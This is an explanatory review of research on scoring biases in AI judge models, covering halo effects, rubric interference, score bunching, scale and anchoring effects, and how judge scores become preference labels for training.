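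Feuer and colleagues also had judges assess some criteria one at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same. The researchers take this as evidence that asking for all the scores at once didn't cause the problem. True halo would also produce a stable ranking, because a chatbot that is better at nearly everything will rank higher on each criterion whether judges score the criteria together or separately.

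### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had much better human data in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had each scored overall and on ten aspects. They selected 12 of these raters, whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every aspect, and combined those 12 raters' scores into a reference.

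The reference scores for separate aspects correlated very closely with the overall reference scores: .993 for complexity, .982 for logicality and .976 for willingness to communicate. Some of this may be halo among the human raters, who had to score each essay overall before scoring the aspects.

Bannò and colleagues then asked three language models to give each score in a separate call. They also checked how well a rater's overall score predicted the reference for each aspect. The table gives the rank correlations. The "single human" is one of the 12 raters, chosen at random for each essay.

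| Rater | Score requested | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The aspect itself | .848 | .810 | .340 |
| GPT-4.1 | Overall | .927 | .921 | .910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | The aspect itself | .753 | .769 | .457 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Overall | .738 | .764 | .754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The aspect itself | .814 | .824 | .554 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Overall | .758 | .771 | .724 |
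| Single human | The aspect itself | .737 | .723 | .696 |
| Single human | Overall | .763 | .762 | .750 |

The best predictor of the reference score for willingness was GPT-4.1's rating of something other than willingness. A judge that ignored the aspect it was asked to rate and repeated its overall impression would therefore do very well on the usual test, correlation with human scores.

However, GPT-4.1 didn't do this, or its two rows would be nearly identical. Its willingness scores differed so much from the reference scores that, judged against them, it separated willingness from overall quality too sharply, much as most of the students in Tallarigo's lecture experiment did. Unreliable reference scores may explain part of this difference, since the human raters agreed least about willingness and involvement, the two aspects that concern the writer's attitude.

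Bannò and colleagues tested whether judges can detect real differences between aspects. They put all ten aspects on a common scale, then compared each learner's scores with that learner's own average. A learner who is well above other learners on most aspects but only average in accuracy has a relative weakness in accuracy. The researchers counted a gap between an aspect score and the learner's average as a strength or weakness if it was at least one standard deviation of such gaps for that aspect. A judge that gave every aspect the same score would identify no strengths or weaknesses. The test measures something close to what Cronbach called differential accuracy.

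They scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the real strengths or weaknesses and penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Flagging every essay would score about 12.

| Rater | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Single human | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The models were about as good as one human rater, but two human raters together did better on average than any of the models. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best cut-off for each aspect, which would raise even a guessing judge's score. But guessing can't plausibly explain why GPT-4.1 scored 74 for finding strengths in complexity, where the single human scored 42. Halo therefore didn't remove all the differences between aspects, at least when the models scored each one separately.

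Bannò and colleagues conclude that language models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages support this only weakly. GPT-4.1 was the only model to beat the single human on weaknesses, and Llama beat the human on strengths.

### The comparison with trained raters

Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking compared halo in judge models and trained raters. On the Brazilian essays, the average correlation between scores for the five competencies was .48 to .79 for the judges, depending on the model, and .64 for the human raters. These figures include true halo, so Sunkavalli based the comparison on residual halo, which adjusts for each essay's overall quality.

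The audit made this comparison twice, with opposite results.

| Comparison | Judge models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered: judges on Brazilian essays, humans on two English tasks | .15 to .49 (mean .26) | .00 to .07 on one task, .26 on the other |
| Later check: first English task | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Later check: second English task | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

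In the pre-registered comparison, the judges' average was .264 and the human average was .148. The difference exceeded the .10 margin Sunkavalli had set by only .016. This result depended on averaging two very different English tasks, because the judges' average was about the same as the human figure for the second task alone. The judges and humans had also scored different essays on different qualities, in different languages.

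An independent review raised this last problem. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the two English tasks on the same traits as the human raters, which took 7,700 more calls. This time, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either task, and on the first task, none showed more than the other rater either.

The result reversed mainly because the human figures rose, while the judges' stayed roughly the same. The same people's residual halo is much higher when the estimate also includes judge models' scores.

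For example, suppose that, after allowing for severity, both human raters give a vivid story 8 on every trait and all 11 judges give it 6. If the data include only the human scores, the story's estimated quality is 8 and the humans' residuals are zero. With all 13 raters, the estimate is the average, about 6.3, so both humans are about 1.7 points above it on every trait. If they also rate other stories lower than the judges do on every trait, each human's residuals on different traits will rise and fall together, which counts as halo. The judges are only about 0.3 points below the average because they make up 11 of the 13 raters.

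The first comparison therefore probably favoured the humans, while the second probably favoured the judges, because most of any impression that the 11 judges shared would be counted as quality. A panel with equal numbers of humans and judges would be fairer, and could be built with the learner essays that Bannò and colleagues used, which had 80 raters each.

Sunkavalli considers the second comparison the better estimate but leaves the question open. The check was not pre-registered, and Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the first result. Sunkavalli acknowledges in the paper that if the original hypothesis had clearly failed, the check might not have been run. Sunkavalli wants a pre-registered study in which judge models and humans score the same essays on the same traits.

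The differences between judges are easier to interpret, since all 12 scored the same Brazilian essays and Sunkavalli estimated their halo together. All six Claude models had residual halo between .15 and .22. Llama 4 Maverick had .16, Llama 3.3 70B had .38, and Nova 2 Lite had the highest at .49. Severity did not predict halo well. Nova 2 Lite was one of the least severe judges, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, had a residual halo of only .20.

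### One call per dimension

The simplest remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays, which took 3,750 calls instead of 750. The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

This test is also some of the best evidence that the judges' scores correlated more than the essays justified. The essays were the same in both set-ups, so true halo can't explain why the scores correlated more strongly when a judge gave them all in one answer. But about half the residual halo remained when the judge couldn't see its other scores, which may come from an overall impression of the essay or from real connections between the competencies that the Rasch model doesn't capture.

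Some of the improvement may also not be real. The models' answers were partly random, and scoring each competency in a separate call makes the random variation in each score independent, which lowers the correlations even if the judge is no better at telling the competencies apart. Sunkavalli reports that halo fell but not whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. This test was not pre-registered either.

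Rao and Callison-Burch provide more evidence on cost and accuracy in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had three inexpensive recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge texts from seven public benchmarks with human labels, including chemistry answers, learner essays and chatbot replies. Each model judged every text twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The criteria were worded the same way both times.

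Separate calls required 5,003 requests per judge instead of 1,021, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, whose figure also reflects a change in which companies hosted the model. A request about one criterion is shorter than a whole-rubric request, and the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way, so resending the text accounts for only part of the total cost.

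Separate calls cost more but brought no clear gain in accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and whose verdicts were the same in both tests. Across 27 comparisons, the judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in four with separate calls and three with whole rubrics, and significantly less accurate in four with either method. The judges were significantly more accurate than Perplexity's Decider, a second model of this kind, in five comparisons with separate calls and six with whole rubrics.

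These counts could hide small changes in accuracy, and the study didn't measure halo. Its judges could reason before answering, while those in Sunkavalli's test could not. Reasoning may reduce the influence of earlier scores, but neither study tested this.

### Training a judge to ignore the other items

Judging each rubric item in a separate call takes a lot of compute when the rubric is long. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each, averages 11.5 items per conversation. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference*, researchers at Peking University and Tencent instead trained judge models to assess all of a rubric's items in one call, treating each as if it were the only one.

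*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one item when the other items in the prompt change. The researchers compared each model's verdicts on single items with its verdicts on the full list. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, individual verdicts matched 89% of the time, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict rules out a full match. If each verdict independently had an 89% chance of matching, all the verdicts on a ten-item list would match only about 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the change, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same request.

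Interference generally grew with the number of items in the list. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions whose items the judge scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two items in the prompt and 0.36 with eight. Reordering the items or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

Interference is broader than halo, because it can push scores apart as well as together. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored a response on three criteria separately and gave it 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. When it scored all three at once, it gave 4, 2 and 4. Comprehension went up and factuality went down, whereas halo should have brought the scores closer together.

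The training method uses the model's own separate judgements as the standard, so it needs no human labels. It repeats four steps:

1. The model being trained, called the student, writes an analysis and verdict for every item in one answer.
2. A program splits the answer into sections, one for each item.
3. A slowly updated copy of the student, called the teacher, processes each analysis with only the relevant item in its prompt. At every token, the teacher's probabilities show what the model would be likely to write if the other items weren't there.
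4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities with the full list move closer to the teacher's.

A second term in the training objective, weighted 0.4, keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would write given the full list. Without it, the model soon stopped producing properly structured answers. The researchers also shuffled the items and sometimes added irrelevant ones.

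The table shows how often a model's verdicts on the full list matched its verdicts on single items, before and after training. FLASK is a set of general instructions with three scored items each.

| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 87% | 77% → 91% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 90% | 77% → 90% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 70% → 84% |
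| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 83% | 71% → 85% | 61% → 72% |

The gains were largest on ResearchQA, and some carried over to new tasks. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B only on ResearchQA, its agreement on FLASK rose from 72% to 82%. They also measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text. In ten examples, the trained model's analysis of an item drew much less on its analyses of other items, which fits the idea that earlier judgements had influenced later ones.

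The method requires retraining all of a model's parameters, so outside users of closed commercial models can't apply it. The trained judges also write longer answers, which reduces the saving from making a single call. Qwen3-8B's answers on HealthBench grew from 405 to 611 tokens on average. The gains were much smaller when Qwen3-14B reasoned at length before answering, because the program then couldn't reliably match each part of the reasoning to an item. On ResearchQA, agreement rose from 77% to 82% with extended reasoning, compared with 90% without it.

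A judge can be consistent without being accurate, so the researchers also compared the models' verdicts on HealthBench with GPT-4.1's. After training, agreement with GPT-4.1 when models saw the full list rose from 73% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 77% to 73% for Qwen3-8B, and changed by about a point or less for the two larger Qwen models. Before training, the two smallest models had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the full list than when they judged items separately. GPT-4.1 is only another judge model, but this casts doubt on treating the separate verdicts as correct.

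The researchers acknowledge that related items can provide useful context. In the earlier visa example, a judge that checks truthfulness first may find that a response invents a form, and then rightly lower its helpfulness score. A judge that is given only the helpfulness question may never check whether the form exists.

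## Whether judge models bunch their scores or follow earlier numbers

A judge model that distinguishes correctness from clarity is still of little use if it gives nearly every response the same score. Its scores may cluster in the middle of the scale (central tendency) or near the top (leniency), but this clustering is an error only if the responses differ in quality. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing the scores with those of experts or another judge, or by having the same judge score different responses.

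### Similar scores or similar responses

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports an extreme case of bunching. Nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families rated answers to ten job interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Of the 4,600 ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", the middle category. Another 14.0% were "Leaning No Hire", 8.4% were "Hire", 0.4% were "Strong Hire", and none were "No Hire".

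The effective number of categories is one way to summarise such a distribution. It is calculated by multiplying each category's share by the natural logarithm of that share, adding up the results, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. The result is 5 if all five ratings are equally common and 1 if every rating is the same. For the interview ratings it is 2.03, so the models' ratings were about as varied as ratings split evenly between two categories.

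This doesn't show that the models were wrong. All ten answers came from one popular online collection of exemplary answers, so probably few of them deserve a "No Hire". No human interviewers rated them, so nobody knows how many categories a good interviewer would have used. Most of the 4,600 ratings are also repeats, because each model rated the same answer 10 or 50 times for each combination of company and job level. The cheaper models did 50, so their ratings dominate the total. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, supplied the most ratings and hardly distinguished between the answers.

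When different judges score the same responses, any difference in their scores must come from the judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models scored the same attempted solutions to research-level maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the Qwen models gave scores close to 10 most of the time. The Qwen scores could still be right if nearly all the solutions were excellent, but that seems unlikely for problems this difficult.

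The reverse comparison gives the same judges different texts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes judges whose scores bunched tightly when they rated gold references, the translations and summaries that a benchmark treats as correct. Some of these judges then rated the output of real systems from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages, and each one's average fell and its scores spread out. The earlier bunching therefore came at least partly from the texts, which were nearly all good.

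Bunching near the top of a scale is more likely to be an error when another judge can tell the responses apart. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models separately scored the two responses in each pair, where GPT-4 had already picked the better one. Their scores crowded near the top of both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale. On the 1-to-5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored GPT-4's choice strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%, partly because of ties. GPT-4's choices are imperfect, and some pairs may have been nearly equal, but that can hardly explain a figure as low as 16.9%.

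Some common measures of accuracy don't penalise bunching. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a rule that gave fixed scores to chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated replies, without reading them. The rule's scores exactly matched the human labels 60.0% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three language models that read the replies. When human labels are concentrated on a few values, a judge can do well on exact agreement by repeating the most common value.

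### Central tendency in clock drawings

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested for central tendency on responses that clearly differed. The responses were drawings from a test that doctors use to screen older people for cognitive impairment, in which the person draws a clock showing a given time. A trained person scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings that also had human scores, about 100 for each score. The prompt described all six score levels.

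GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. Its scores differed from the human scores by 0.67 points on average, and 92% were within one point. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern more strongly.

Any imperfect rater would do some of this, because a 0 can only be scored too high by mistake and a 5 can only be scored too low. A fairer test is whether language models make more errors toward the middle than another rater of similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. The trained model was within one point 91% of the time. Errors toward the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's. GPT-5 does err toward the middle more often, but by much less than the figures for the two ends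 of the scale suggest.

GPT-5 also scored differently at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two of those that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart fairly well but underused the lowest score. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. It seems more likely that GPT-5 couldn't tell the 4s from the 5s than that it could use the top score but underused it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A judge that merely underused the top score would still give more 5s to the better drawings.

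The researchers then tested two changes to GPT-5's prompt separately. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, in case the model needed examples of what a 0 or a 5 looks like. The other removed the medical wording, in case it made the model cautious.

| Prompt | Average error | Correct on drawings that deserved a 0 | Correct on drawings that deserved a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
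| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The scored drawings helped a good deal at the top of the scale but only slightly at the bottom. Removing the medical wording made the scores worse overall, so caution about medical matters probably wasn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned people's dislike of extreme ratings from training on human preferences, which would support the view that judge models err as people do. They didn't test this explanation. They found the same pattern of errors in GPT-5's scores for a second set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

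They also warn that these errors could affect screening, but they counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so turning a 0 into a 1 or a 5 into a 4 doesn't change anyone's result. Such errors would matter more to a doctor who wants to know how severe the impairment is or whether it is getting worse.

### The audit's compression test

Human scores also contain errors, which can make an accurate judge look as if it avoids the ends of the scale. This problem arose in Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking. On the Brazilian essays, the judge models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. This looks like severe compression, meaning that the judges shrank the differences between weak and strong essays.

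But sorting essays by their human scores would produce some of this pattern even with a perfect judge, because of regression to the mean. Cases chosen for their extreme measurements tend to be less extreme when measured again. Suppose 90 essays all deserve a 6, but a slightly erratic rater gives 30 of them a 5, 30 a 6 and 30 a 7. A perfect judge gives all 90 a 6. If we sort the essays by the rater's scores, the judge seems one point too generous to the "weak" essays and one point too harsh to the "strong" ones, but this pattern comes entirely from the rater's errors.

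A second human rater solves this problem if the two raters' errors are independent. The second rater also makes mistakes, but has no reason to underrate the same essays the first rater underrated. In the example, the second rater's scores will average about 6 in all three groups. If we sort the essays by the first rater's scores and compare the judge with the second rater, the apparent compression disappears unless the judge really does compress its scores.

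The Brazilian essays had only one human score each, so Sunkavalli ran this test on the four sets of English essays. For each of the 11 judges, the slope measures how the gap between the judge's score and the second rater's score changed from weak essays to strong ones, and a negative slope means the judge compressed its scores.

- On set 1, all 11 judges had negative slopes, with a median of −0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5.
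- On set 7, all 11 were negative again, with a median of −3.28 points on a range of 12.
- On set 2, there was no compression.
- On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the median slope was +2.04 points on a range of 25. The judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

Judge models therefore compress their scores on some tasks, but not generally. Sunkavalli treats the Brazilian figures as an upper limit and describes the whole analysis as exploratory. Each clock drawing also had a single reference score, so regression to the mean may have inflated the errors at the ends of that scale too. Regression is less likely to explain why GPT-5 made more of these errors than the trained image model, because both were scored against the same references.

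Severity may explain part of the difference between the essay sets. A judge that usually takes off three points can take off only one when an essay deserves one point more than the minimum, so it will be less severe on weak essays than on strong ones. The judges were most severe on sets 1 and 7, where their scores were on average about 24% and 31% of the scoring range below the human scores, compared with 14% on set 2 and 8% on set 8. With only four sets, this could be a coincidence.

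When a judge compresses its scores, subtracting its average severity isn't enough, because weak essays will still score too high and strong ones too low. A correction could also stretch the scores. Sunkavalli tested shifting alone and shifting with stretching on the Brazilian essays, using 100 human-scored essays to set each judge's correction. The typical error was 191 points with no correction, 160 after shifting and 154 after shifting and stretching, and the last two are too close to distinguish. Stretching may add so little because it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Cronbach's example of the teacher and the IQ estimates showed that an uncertain judge should keep its scores fairly close together.

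### How the scale changes the scores

Several studies have found that judge models' scores don't convert proportionally from one scale to another. A response that gets 4 out of 5 may not get about 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100. This suggests that the models don't just form an opinion and then translate it into a number, since the choice of scale would then hardly matter.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on all three. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot responses, summaries and toxic statements. Both people and models could use fractions such as 3.5, so they could make equally fine distinctions on every scale.

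For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then measured agreement between the two averages with the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group consistently scores higher than the other. Agreement was .853 on the 0-to-5 scale, .840 on the 0-to-100 scale and .805 on the 0-to-10 scale.

The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small and doesn't hold for every task. For similarity between sentences, 0 to 100 was better (.928 against .905). For MT-Bench responses, the task closest to preference labelling, 0 to 10 was the best of the three (.570, against .517 for 0 to 5). Each of these comparisons used only 25 items. The poor result for 0 to 10 is more consistent, since five of the six models agreed least with people on that scale. But the students also agreed least with one another on it, so the models may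 not be the only cause.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 scoring ranges, some deliberately odd, by having GPT-5-mini score the same responses with the same criteria on each. After conversion to a common scale of 0 to 100, an average of 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 had the most such differences, with 24.0% of scores differing by more than 10 points. For the ordinary scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, the figure was about 10%.

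Scores moved more on tasks that require judgement, such as rating writing, than on tasks with a correct answer, such as maths (19.9% against 11.8%). Some of this movement is probably variation between runs. In a later test of wider and narrower ranges, only 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points when the range was 0.74 to 1.48. Kim and colleagues had no human scores for these comparisons, so their results show that the scale matters but not which scale is best.

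The largest changes may come from a tendency to give round numbers. With a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with only 16.0% for a range from 6 to 7. A judge that tends to give round numbers might score an excellent response 7 when the maximum is 7.2. That score converts to 80 out of 100, even though the judge may have identified no flaws in the response.

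### Contrastive decoding

Moving a five-point scale up or down by one can change how well a judge ranks texts. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small Llama and Qwen models score the coherence of news summaries from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human scores ranged from .257 on the 2-to-6 scale to .426 on the 3-to-7 scale, though a good judge should do equally well on all four five-point scales.

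The models had favourite scores that depended on the range. With a scale of 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly gave a 4, the middle score, while the smaller Qwen models mostly gave a 2, the lowest. Models from the same family tended to share a favourite, and Fujinuma used this to correct them. The method, called contrastive decoding, combines the judge with a smaller model from its own family, known as the assistant:

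1. The judge reads the summary and produces a probability for each possible score.
2. The assistant does the same with the same prompt.
3. For each score, a program calculates log(judge's probability) − λ × log(assistant's probability).
4. The score with the highest result becomes the final score.

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and Fujinuma chose it using a tenth of the articles. If λ is 0.5, step 3 amounts to dividing the judge's probability by the square root of the assistant's. In this invented example, the summary deserves a 5, but both models tend to give 4s.

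| Score | Judge's probability | Assistant's probability | Judge's probability ÷ √(assistant's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .01 | .01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | .05 | .05 | 0.22 |
| 4 | .50 | .80 | 0.56 |
| 5 | .40 | .10 | 1.26 |
| 6 | .04 | .04 | 0.20 |

The correction changes the judge's score from 4 to 5 because the judge gave 5 a much higher probability than the assistant did. The method assumes that what the two models have in common is mostly bias, and that the larger model's advantage lies in how well it assesses the text.

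The next table shows the rank correlations with human scores before and after the correction. The assistants were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion.

| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | .384 → .363 | .452 → .458 |
| 1 to 5 | .309 → .390 | .468 → .470 |
| 2 to 6 | .257 → .337 | .313 → .426 |
| 3 to 7 | .426 → .408 | .336 → .398 |
| Average | .344 → .375 | .392 → .438 |

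The correction helped most on the scales where the judge had done badly. It made hardly any difference to Qwen on the two lowest ranges and made Llama slightly worse on two of the four. For someone free to choose the scale, picking a good one may help as much as the correction, since Qwen did better on an uncorrected 1-to-5 scale than on a corrected 2-to-6 one.

The assistant also has to be a poor judge. The small Llama assistant's scores were almost unrelated to human scores, so subtracting them removed little except a preference for certain numbers. When Fujinuma used a Qwen assistant with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the larger model's correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell from .470 to .282. The better assistant often recognised the right score too, so the subtraction made that score less likely to be chosen. Asato and colleagues' correction avoids this problem by measuring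 number preferences without any text to judge, but it can't detect a preference that appears only when the model is judging something.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Some AI systems revise a text repeatedly until a judge model accepts it, and the score for one draft may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this affects the new score. Eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts, all by GPT-5.2, were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. They stayed the same throughout, but the prompt had three versions:

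- The baseline prompt contained the task, the response and the rubric.
- The revision prompt added a note that the response was a revision.
- The earlier-score prompt added the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers picked the earlier scores at random, so those scores carried no information about the response. Each model scored each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures. The table compares the earlier-score prompt with the baseline.

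| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in average score was larger than chance would explain for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though only barely for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. It averaged 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. Scores also fell where they had room to rise, so the result isn't explained by the many texts that scored close to 5 at baseline. Among the 60 combinations of model and text with a baseline average between 3 and 4.5, scores fell in 50, and the average fall across all 60 was 0.23 points.

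The added information lowered scores, but these results don't show that the earlier score did so by itself, because the earlier-score prompt also contained an attempt number and a differently worded block of text. Isolating the number's effect would have required an otherwise identical prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. A judge might also mark down a text simply because someone has already rejected it, whatever score it received, which would not be anchoring.

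Two smaller tests on GPT-4.1 help separate these explanations. Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 and kept everything else the same. On a piece of creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 at baseline to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. This doesn't look like anchoring, since a 1.0 should have pulled the score down much further than a 3.9. On a summary, however, the new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one, as expected under anchoring.

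The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers when it scored the summary. The warning seems to have removed the effect of the earlier score's size, but the average still fell 0.46 points below the baseline, about as much as without the warning (0.43). Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased both the effect of the earlier score's size and the overall drop. These results come from one model and one text.

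The experiment used only failing scores, so it can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one. Whether the judges made a mistake is also debatable. Nobody told them that the earlier scores were random, and a sensible person would give some weight to a colleague's verdict. But the score was supposedly for an earlier draft, so it was weak evidence about the new one, and a developer who wants an independent judgement of the new draft doesn't get one.

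Kapetanovic and colleagues found stronger evidence of a pull toward a particular answer when the earlier judgement was a category. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories, and people had already established the correct category for each message. The researchers compared its accuracy on 219 messages with and without an earlier label chosen at random from the two wrong categories. The wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, from 76.3% to 68.5%, and raised agreement with that label by 7.3 points. Nearly all the new errors went to the category in the prompt, whereas they should have been divided between the two wrong categories if the extra text had merely confused the model. In this task, telling the model to ignore the earlier label removed the loss of accuracy.

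### Scores attached to reference answers

A judge's prompt sometimes includes a reference answer, an already scored response to the same question. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how this score can shift all of a judge's ratings. The researchers became interested in the problem when they added one example of a 4-point answer to a financial advice judge's prompt and the judge's scores for unrelated answers changed.

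They tested five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on two benchmarks with human scores from 1 to 5. Both benchmarks supplied a reference answer worth 5 for each question. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote further reference answers to match the rubric's descriptions of scores of 1 to 4, and checked each other's work. Each judge then scored the same responses without a reference answer, and again with a reference answer at each of the five levels.

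Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5. When the prompt contained a reference answer with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to that number. A reference answer with a score of 5 didn't have this effect, and it produced the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores on both benchmarks. However, it changed many individual scores, including about 46% of GPT-4o's, compared with 16% to 25% when the researchers reordered or relabelled the rubric.

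Anchoring on the number is only one possible explanation, because the text of the reference answer changed along with its score. A mediocre answer labelled 3 gives a judge little information about what a 5 looks like, so the judge may keep its scores near 3. A perfect answer shows what a response should contain, so the judge can mark others down for whatever they lack. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate the effect of the number from that of the text. Developers also put scored examples in prompts to teach a judge their standard, and a single example from the middle of the scale could make its scoring worse overall.

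## Which errors reach the preference label

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so a judge model can get every score wrong and still produce the right label. For example, it might give a 2 and a 3 to responses that deserve a 4 and a 5. Which errors change the label depends partly on how the developer turns scores into labels.

### From scores to labels

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) described a pipeline that several developers of open models have since adapted. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored one aspect at a time, with all four responses in the same prompt. The researchers averaged each response's four scores to decide which response in a pair was better.

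This gave 340,025 labelled pairs. The four responses to each prompt make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 in total. About 11% of these are missing, probably because the two responses had equal averages.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar pipeline in which GPT-4o rates four responses on the same four aspects. The response with the highest average becomes the "chosen" one, and a random response with a lower average becomes the "rejected" one. The final data contain more than 270,000 pairs for the smaller model and 330,000 for the larger one.

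Other pipelines skip the scores and have the judge choose between the two responses directly, as Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RMBoost*.

Some preference labels don't come from a judge. In Shen and colleagues' own method, the label is chosen first, and a language model then writes a second response that is deliberately better or worse than the first response. About 20,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs were made similarly. GPT-4o loosened one requirement in a prompt, and a response to the looser prompt became the rejected response to the original prompt.

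### Which errors cancel out

A simple formula shows which errors can change a label. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established model of judging. Suppose a judge's average score for a response, over several aspects, is

mean score = s + b × [(1 − h) × q + h × g]

- q is the true average quality of the response over the aspects.
- g is the judge's overall impression of the response, on the same scale.
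- h is the weight of halo. At 0, the judge scores each aspect on its merits, and at 1, it gives every aspect the overall impression.
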